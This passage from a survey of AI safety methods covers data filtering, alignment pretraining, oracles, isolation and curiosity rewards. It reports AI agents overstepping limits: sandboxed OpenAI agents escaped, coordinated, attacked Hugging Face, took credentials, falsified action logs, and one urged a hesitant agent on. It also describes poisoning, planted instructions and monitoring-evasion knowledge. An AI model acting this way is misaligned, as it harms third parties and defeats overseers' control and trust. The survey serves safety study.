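4. **Retraining.** They train a new model from scratch on what is left, topped up so that it gets as much text as before.

The classifier used less than 1% of the compute that training took. Fixing a filtering mistake can take far more, because developers may not discover that a filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

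Any cut-off will miss some unwanted documents and remove some harmless ones. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues. The table applies those figures to a hypothetical collection of 1 million documents, 10,000 of them unwanted, and compares the results with those for an invented, higher cut-off.

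| | Lower cut-off (98% recall, 44% precision) | Higher cut-off (90% recall, 80% precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents removed | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Unwanted documents missed | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents lost | about 12,500 | 2,250 |

The lower cut-off removes more harmless documents than unwanted ones. It removes only about 1.3% of harmless documents, but many of these probably come from related subjects such as medicine. The higher cut-off keeps most of the harmless documents that the lower one removes, but lets through five times as many unwanted documents.

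The missed documents matter more if a model can learn from very little text. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a small model by filtering its training data, a mixture of English and Spanish children's stories. When they let even a small share of the Spanish stories through, the model's Spanish improved quickly. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so a filter that works well enough for today's models may not for their successors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an unanswered question.

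### What a filtered model doesn't know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document containing at least two of the listed terms. These documents made up 8–9% of the collection.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless subjects closely related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no clear loss outside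 biology.

More importantly, filtering made it harder for attackers to restore the removed knowledge by retraining an open-weight model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals when a harmful subject comes up.

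O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. Somebody who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that getting good data would be harder, noting that the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The difficulty of getting data seems a fair defence against an amateur but a weak one against a government.

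Filtering gave no protection when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking helped against this, which is a reason to use both methods, but no combination of methods worked against fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt together.

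This failure may matter less when an attacker needs only a single fact that can be looked up. An attacker who can find the right paper and give it to the model can also read it, so the model may add little. The failure may matter more with a capable agent that could find fifty papers, notice which ones contradict each other and turn them into a plan, because a novice could not do that by reading them. The models in the experiment were far too weak to test this, scoring only a little over 50% on the original questions even without filtering.

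The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and connect that model to a specialist database only when a trusted user needs the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect the invented documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

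An Anthropic study found a more modest effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance, with no loss of useful abilities. According to a summary of the paper, the score fell from 33.7% to about 30.8%. These numbers fit a chance score of 25%, which would put the unfiltered model 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above it, so filtering removed a third of a small amount of knowledge. The study supports filtering, but it doesn't show how much harmful knowledge would remain in a model that would otherwise have known a lot.

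### Removing words instead of documents

Dangerous passages often appear inside harmless documents. Removing whole documents wastes good text, but leaving them in can let the model learn from the dangerous passages, even when these are short. For example, OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from the few words of French that occasionally appeared in its English training documents.

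Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the related subject of biology. A small classifier labels each token in context, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. During training, the model either receives the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them, or receives a blank marker in their place.

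Filtering tokens removed less biology knowledge than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering directly changes prediction error, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models on questions from medical exams. The filtered models scored near chance on two exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but not in other subjects.

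Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging, since people worry most about the largest models. However, larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to relearn the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work if developers lower the cut-off and have enough pretraining compute to make up for the lost text.

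Rathi and Radford found that replacing medical tokens with the marker made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions, even though the models knew less about medicine. After the same refusal training, these models refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained on data with whole documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

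Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model only has to distinguish the familiar from the unfamiliar. If so, it should struggle to tell two unfamiliar subjects apart, and they found that their filtered models did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Developers therefore could not easily train such a model to discuss one subject missing from its training data and refuse another.

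### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

Developers can also leave dangerous text in the training data and control where the model stores what it learns from that text. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small group of weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text that a classifier has labelled as unwanted, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text that is clearly harmless, the developers switch off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change all the weights. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

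Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method than with filtering. Text that the classifier misses still mostly changes the reserved weights, so much of what the model learns from it is removed along with them. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, although training became about 6% less efficient. Restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

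*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module for each of four areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stands in for specialised code. Since each module can be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. A vetted laboratory could use a version with virology while the public uses one without it. With filtering, each version would need its own training run.

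GRAM closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But its test of whether an attacker could restore the dangerous knowledge was much easier to pass than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because it used only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth as many. Also, unlike a model trained on filtered data, the complete GRAM model contains the dangerous knowledge until the developer deletes the relevant module, so a thief who copied the complete weights would get that knowledge too.

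Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production models and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them.

### Facts can be left out more easily than skills

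An experiment on children's stories illustrates entanglement. Roland and colleagues trained a model without stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". It still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. The other stories contain most of what a model needs to continue a story about a deadline.

Dangerous abilities differ in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data. Laboratory methods for making a virus more infectious are an example. A model can't easily work them out from novels and news reports, and the documents that contain them use a distinctive vocabulary that a filter can detect.

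Bengio and colleagues likewise find filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published between their two annual reports, says, for example, that filtering may prevent a model from helping with weapons development but may not prevent it from producing offensive text. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also failed for some niche scientific topics, probably because a niche topic shares so much with the field around it that a model can infer much of what was filtered out.

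Hacking is mostly a skill, and someone who can find and repair a flaw in a program already knows most of what is needed to exploit it. Developers could leave out collections of attack tools and detailed accounts of break-ins, which might make a weak model less useful to criminals. But to remove the underlying ability, they would have to remove the ability to program, which is among the most valuable things these models do. GRAM's result on cybersecurity does not settle the matter, because Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted research papers about cybersecurity, not whether it could break into anything.

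Persuasion is even harder to filter out. People write arguments, advertisements, apologies and love letters to influence a reader, and a model trained without them would learn little about how people write. The same is true of making long plans or noticing what another person believes. All of these appear throughout ordinary writing, so there is no separate set of documents to remove.

Filtering can therefore do more about biological misuse than about loss of control, since a system that escaped its operators would rely mainly on general skills. One partial exception is factual knowledge about how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which developers could leave out of the training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that detailed discussions of this monitoring could help a model infer when somebody is watching.

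### Text about AI can shape how a model behaves

A language model learns from what people have written about AI, including novels about murderous computers and technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers. When developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave the way those texts describe AI behaving. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training data about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI by cutting about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two others, they added invented papers, news articles and stories in which AI systems faced a serious choice and behaved badly or well. The additions made up about 1% of the training data.

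The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always offers the model something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The researchers invented documents about only some of the situations, to see whether any effect would carry over to the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any later training.

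| Training data | Situations that the invented documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The bad examples had a small effect, which did not carry over to other situations. Tice and colleagues think the good examples worked because many describe an AI system that considers the harmful action and decides against it. These give the model an example to follow, which it lacks if its training data contains nothing about such choices.

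The advantage persisted after all the models went through the same fine-tuning, which included ordinary safety examples. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. Developers may not need to add the examples early. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training, the rate after fine-tuning was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout (both without the extra instruction). Adding the examples lowered average performance on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

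These effects are large for such a small change, but they were measured on multiple-choice answers. The models were too weak to work as agents, so nobody knows whether a model that picks the right answer would also act on it during a long task with real tools. A model could also learn from the invented documents what a good answer looks like without acquiring any tendency to behave well. Tice and colleagues did not use the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on, which might weaken the effect.

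### Why some bad data can help

In the same experiment, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI at first chose the bad option more often than the ordinary model but, oddly, less often after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that having many examples of bad behaviour in the training data may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target. They cite Li and colleagues, who found earlier that including some toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to correct afterwards.

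O'Brien and colleagues discuss that work alongside a similar study by Maini and colleagues. In both studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes more vulnerable to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data, even after the same safety training. The proposed reason is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

This seems to contradict the success of filtering in biology. O'Brien and colleagues think the results differ because of what developers are trying to remove. A model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory method, but not to be rude or go along with a harmful request. Removing the worst examples of such behaviour therefore leaves the model quite able to produce it and less able to recognise it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far, including Rathi and Radford's finding about refusals. If it is right, developers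 should remove dangerous facts and keep descriptions of bad behaviour, preferably alongside descriptions of good behaviour.

### How harmless-looking data can go wrong

Everything so far assumes that developers can judge a document by its contents. Four findings weaken that assumption.

**A little narrow training can change a model broadly.** Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training very small models on bad advice. A developer who filters pretraining data carefully can therefore undo part of that work by fine-tuning on a small, careless set of examples. Tice and colleagues found that good pretraining did not prevent this in their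 tests. Later measures do better. One is to state during training that the user asked for the bad behaviour, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit.

**Traits can pass between models through data unrelated to those traits.** In the best-known demonstration of this effect, called subliminal learning, researchers made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists also came to favour owls more. Harmful tendencies spread in a similar way. A filter for harmful content could not catch this, because the lists contain none. The effect largely disappears when the two models start from different weights, so the danger is greatest when a company trains a new model on text from a model with the same or similar starting weights. Recording which model wrote each piece of training data would help more than inspecting the text.

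**A model can infer facts that nobody told it.** Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no training example had identified it. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge in the same way from documents that a filter had approved. Nobody has shown this happening with weapons. Working out a city from a few distances is much easier than reconstructing a laboratory method, because many steps in such a method depend on experience that people rarely write down. But the risk grows with the model's ability to reason, so filtering probably works better for weaker models than for stronger ones.

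**A small number of malicious documents can be enough to poison a model.** In data poisoning, an attacker puts text on the web in the hope that developers will train on it. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the malicious documents were a much smaller share of the total.

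A filter that caught 98% of such documents would leave 5 out of 250, and the attacker would need 12,500 to get 250 through. However, the 98% applies to documents about biology, which have a recognisable vocabulary, while a poisoned document can be about anything. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and the experiment didn't measure how many documents a more complicated behaviour would take. Better defences against this kind of attack are to take data from sources that outsiders can't easily edit and to test the finished model for strange reactions.

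### What developers say they filter

Most leading developers use at least basic filtering as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford. Developers say much less about what they remove. OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of its open-weight model gpt-oss, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter thoroughly but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

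Anthropic says it currently limits access to dangerous knowledge with refusal training and classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It describes its work on filtering training data as research and does not say which of its released models, if any, were trained on filtered data.

Casper and colleagues report that a test of data filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective, which seems to conflict with the results from *Deep Ignorance*. The conflict could be due to a weak filter, the larger model or different tests. Outside researchers can't tell which, because developers' published descriptions of their models often leave out how much data they removed and how much compute they used to do so.

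## Is a system safer if it sees only data that people have prepared?

The fifth item on the list of eight, "no access to raw data from the environment", could mean two things. It may mean that a system should get no live input while it runs, such as unchecked web pages, camera images or emails. Or it may mean that developers should not train a system on unprocessed recordings, which is similar to filtering training text. The arguments below mainly concern live input.

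A ban on all live input would make a system useless, because even a typed question is live input. A workable rule would let the system read only what a person has chosen and checked. A chatbot without tools comes close to meeting this rule, but a user can still paste in a web page that nobody has checked.

### What isolation is supposed to prevent

One argument for allowing a system only prepared data is that a system with less information about the world also learns less about its own situation, so it has less information to use if it pursues a plan its operators would reject. Another is that strangers can't plant instructions in what it reads. A language model receives its developer's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of words, so it can follow a sentence on the page as if it were an instruction. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox may open a message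 with instructions to forward all the others.

The third argument is about feedback between a system's actions and its training. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a system whose behaviour happens to bring it more computing power. The extra power improves its score, so training reinforces resource-acquiring behaviour. A system that trains on a fixed set of records can't change those records by acting, so it can't learn the behaviour this way.

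The same survey sorts systems by whether they have inputs, outputs, both or neither, and finds risks even in isolated ones. A program without inputs might still print persuasive arguments for suicide. A system with no outputs that only watches television might learn that its surroundings are artificial and seek access to the outside world. Even a sealed simulation of artificial life could in principle evolve something that breaks out. These examples are speculative, but the first shows that restricting a system's inputs isn't enough, because its outputs can still do harm.

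### Systems that only answer questions

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that its box is perfect, so it can affect the world only through its answers. They point out that a skilled oracle could still trick or bribe its operators into releasing it, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release.

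Forecasts create a less obvious version of the same problem. An oracle rewarded for being right can earn that reward by wording an answer so that people make it come true. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), people who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that leads them to prevent the danger, which makes the forecast false.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is the counterfactual oracle. Now and then, at random, the operators hide its answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares the answer with what happened. The oracle earns a reward only in those cases:

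R = H × S(F, o)

F is the quantity being forecast, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. H is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a score that is highest, on average, when o equals the expected value of F. Since the oracle gains nothing when people read its answer, its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody did. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual state of the world because that state no longer affects its reward.

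Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raises the real profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do best to forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be perfectly accurate and would have raised the profit by 75%.

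Training a counterfactual oracle safely is slow and restricts what its operators can do. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if operators hide one in a hundred, 1,000 lessons take 100,000 questions, and each lesson has to wait for the outcome. The operators must also act as the question supposes. For example, an oracle can learn to predict whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment in the cases where its answer stays hidden. After hiding one oracle's answer, the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

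Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that people have checked. But several safe answers may be unsafe in combination. If each oracle can choose among 32 harmless messages, two oracles can produce 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. Each oracle should therefore receive its reward and shut down before the next one starts.

Both designs restrict a system's output more than its input. The counterfactual oracle needs fresh data from the world to score its hidden answers, although it can't influence that data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a more recent design, "Scientist AI", which limits a system's output to its best estimates of probabilities. One proposed use is as a guardrail on other AI systems, which would break a strict ban on live input because the guardrail has to read what those systems are doing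 now.

### A model with no idea of itself

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes proposed a system that would know about the world but not about itself. It would learn to predict missing parts of recorded data, perhaps all the data on the internet, without forming any concept of "me". If it read a news story about an AI project running on a supercomputer in Mexico, it would not conclude that it was that project.

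People would have such a system find the most probable story in which somebody discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, rather than ask it for advice. They would then read the story and try the cure. Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it exists can't plan to protect itself or manipulate its readers. He acknowledged that a story might leave out a fatal side effect, and suggested asking follow-up questions about each proposed treatment. The stories might also feature the system itself once it became famous, so he would ask for one in which people with no access to an AI oracle find the cure.

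Byrnes presented this as brainstorming and later withdrew two of his examples of self-unaware systems. A commenter replied that a predictor does better if it knows it is part of the world it predicts, so a good enough one might develop a self-model anyway. He accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but thought nobody knew how to build one or tell in advance whether a system would be one.

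Another commenter doubted that removing every trace of the system's own influence from its data would work. He had worked at a company that stripped customers' names from its records to meet the legal standard, but its staff later found that they could still narrow each record down to about three people on average. Byrnes agreed that such cleaning would be very difficult. He preferred to keep facts about the running program out of the model, which he saw as a software design problem, but he had not worked out how to do so.

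### Science without people, and a controlled upbringing

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a narrower option, "STEM AI", which would be trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use tools for reading its internal states to check that it was not modelling anything else. A system without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much worse at tricking people.

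Hubinger doubts that restricting a system's data is enough to make it safe. A system that considers only scientific problems might still create another model that considers other things. STEM AI could bring enormous benefits, such as new medicines, but it couldn't help to align other AI systems, because that work requires thinking about people. It might therefore speed up technology, including AI, without making the next systems any safer.

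In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang rely for safety on the order in which a system learns. They expect a general AI to start out like a baby, with little knowledge, and want its developers to control its education. Learning to read and gaining internet access would together give the system a lot of knowledge suddenly, so developers should delay that combination until they are comfortable with its progress. An infant system couldn't talk its way out of confinement or hide its abilities, and developers should have time to step in before it could. They don't promise safety in advance because, in their view, no proof can cover a system that adapts to an environment its designers can't foresee.

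Language models learn in almost the opposite order. Before anyone teaches them how to behave, pretraining exposes them to a large part of what people have written, so a model that can hold a conversation already knows something of the wider world. A developer could still withhold live access from such a model, but much of the knowledge that Bieger and colleagues wanted to delay would already be in its weights.

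### Isolation that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on a difficult set of hacking tasks. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

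According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained passwords and other credentials for live systems. The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the activity behind it until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and promises stricter isolation and more monitoring.

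In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to find the same kind of activity, and they decided they did not need to stop the test.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to review, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. These limits cast little doubt on the main point, since OpenAI itself reports that the isolation failed.

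The incident is weaker evidence about a system that has only ever seen prepared data, because these agents knew a great deal about computer networks, their task was to break into software, and they ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's released products. But it does undermine the assumption of a perfect box, on which Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs rely. The sandboxes needed a connection to an internal service so that agents could install software, and the agents used that connection to get out.

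Isolation can also give an agent a reason to try to break out. In one of OpenAI's training tasks in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that were available only online. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access, and it tried unsuccessfully to break through the restriction. Developers who cut a system off from live data therefore need to give it tasks that it can do without that data, or teach it to stop and report when it can't do a task.

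### Can a system tell that it is being tested?

Keeping a system away from live data doesn't stop it from recognising a test. Manek found signs of such recognition in models that had only the wording of the prompt to go on, though those signs don't show that a model will behave differently when it recognises a test.

OpenAI's agents acted on a mistaken belief about their test. Some used their unauthorised internet access to read the research paper and code behind the test. They concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether it was right, and many kept attacking for days after they had the answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. METR also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained successful falsifications, all small.

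Live data gave the agents more detail about the test, some of it wrong, but they already knew that they had a task and a score. To withhold that knowledge, developers would also have to change the training data and the tests. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a model's training data, but they measured which actions the model chose, not whether it could recognise a test. Researchers could test this directly by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about AI evaluation, then comparing how well they tell tests from real use.

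### Instructions from strangers

The case for prepared data is stronger when the threat is planted instructions. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Such messages could not have reached the agents if they had been limited to reading material that people had checked.

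AI agents can also plant instructions for systems outside their own group. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, agents that had deliberately been given internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in the summer of 2026, in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some of these actions planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems.

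Checking inputs moves this danger to the people or programs that do the checking. It also offers little protection if an attacker has already poisoned the model's training data.

### What prepared data leaves out

People make mistakes when they prepare data. A doctor who summarises a patient's notes may omit an important symptom, and a system that sees only the summary can't check the notes. If the same few people prepare everything, their mistakes will also tend to be consistent, so the system has no conflicting evidence that would reveal them.

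A system without live data can't detect when its information has gone out of date, so it may keep recommending a medicine that a regulator withdrew last week. However, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a system that depends on real-time information, such as a satellite position, may fail when it loses access. A vehicle that uses a stored map doesn't have that weakness, but it could hit a wall built after the map was made.

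The hardest objection to overcome is probably commercial, because companies increasingly want agents that browse, buy and reply, and these agents need data that nobody has prepared in advance. A coding agent has to read the current version of a program, and a customer-service agent needs today's orders. Prepared data is enough for proving a theorem, translating a book or searching a fixed archive.

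People also cannot check everything such an agent reads. If an agent opens 500 pages a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking each day's pages would take almost 17 hours, or about two working days. A company would soon hand the job to software, probably another language model. That model would then read the raw data, and an attacker could aim the planted instructions at it instead.

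## Is a system without curiosity safer?

A system that reads only prepared data has little to explore, but one that acts in the world can look for new information by itself. The sixth of the eight properties would rule this out, because it requires that the system not be curious or seek novelty. In machine learning, curiosity usually means an extra reward during training for reaching situations that the system predicts badly.

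### A reward for surprise

Developers add a curiosity reward because many tasks give almost no feedback. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a maze of nine rooms in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room and 0 for everything else. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the room, so they never received a reward to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

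A widely used version of the reward comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*:

total reward = task reward + η × prediction error

The agent has a second network that predicts what it will observe after each action. Both the prediction and the observation are short lists of numbers, and the prediction error is half the squared distance between them. The factor η sets the weight given to curiosity. Researchers call the second term an intrinsic reward because it depends on the agent's own predictions and not on the task.

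Suppose η is 0.01 and each observation is two numbers. The agent opens an unfamiliar door. Its network predicts (1, 3) and the observation is (2, 4), so the error is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1 and the bonus is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. In a familiar corridor, the network predicts (1, 3) and the observation is (1.1, 3.1), so the error is 0.01 and the bonus is 0.0001. The bonus for opening the door is a hundred times larger, so training makes the agent more likely to open it again. As the network learns what is behind the door, the bonus shrinks and other unexplored places become more rewarding by comparison.

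The bonus never shrinks if the observation is random. This is the "noisy TV" problem, named after a television that shows static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as a reward. If every press of a remote control produces an error of 1, 200 presses earn 2, twice the reward for finding the goal in the maze. Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze, and it slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training.

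Pathak and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making the network ignore anything that the agent can't influence and that doesn't affect it, such as leaves moving in the wind. This doesn't work if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then change the picture. An older remedy is to reward the agent only when its errors get smaller over time, so that it gets no reward for watching static, but such progress is hard to measure.

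An agent stuck in front of a television is useless but not dangerous. Burda and colleagues got a more worrying result when they trained agents on curiosity alone, without any signal that a game had ended. They write that death is "just another transition" for such an agent. The agents avoided dying only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Outside a game, a fire or a chemical spill creates a situation the agent has never seen, so the formula rewards it for causing one.

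Two curious agents playing Pong against each other did something similar but harmless. Their rallies grew so long that the program running the game reached a limit, began changing colours at random and stopped responding.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

An agent that explores has to try actions whose effects it doesn't know. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without that assumption.

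Their theorem concerns agents with a strong guarantee of eventual success. Let V be the reward that an agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less, and let V* be the most that any agent could expect from the same position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V* − V → 0 as time passes

in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Cohen and colleagues add a "No Heaven" assumption about the agent's actual environment, which is that no course of action there leads to almost maximal reward forever.

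Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since anything able to do much in the real world also has ways to destroy itself.

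The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan 50 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a computable environment that looks exactly like the real one so far, but gives maximal reward forever after the 51st attempt.
3. In that environment, an agent that never makes the 51st attempt stays well short of the best possible result. This breaks the guarantee, so the agent must try every plan again and again without end.
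4. If one of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which falls towards zero.

If ε is 1%, the chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

The guarantee doesn't protect the agent, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because no agent could do better from there. The theorem also covers any event that would show up in the agent's observations, not just the agent's own destruction, so an agent with this guarantee would eventually cause any observable disaster that stayed within its power.

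However, the theorem gives no timescale for any of this, and no system in use has the guarantee that the theorem requires. An agent can also explore for a while and then stop. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and maximises its expected reward. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first but might start to give 1 at some unknown time. At the beginning, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even though it may miss a better reward. The theorem is therefore an argument against unlimited exploration, and it supports few conclusions about a system that stops exploring.

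### Search without a fixed goal

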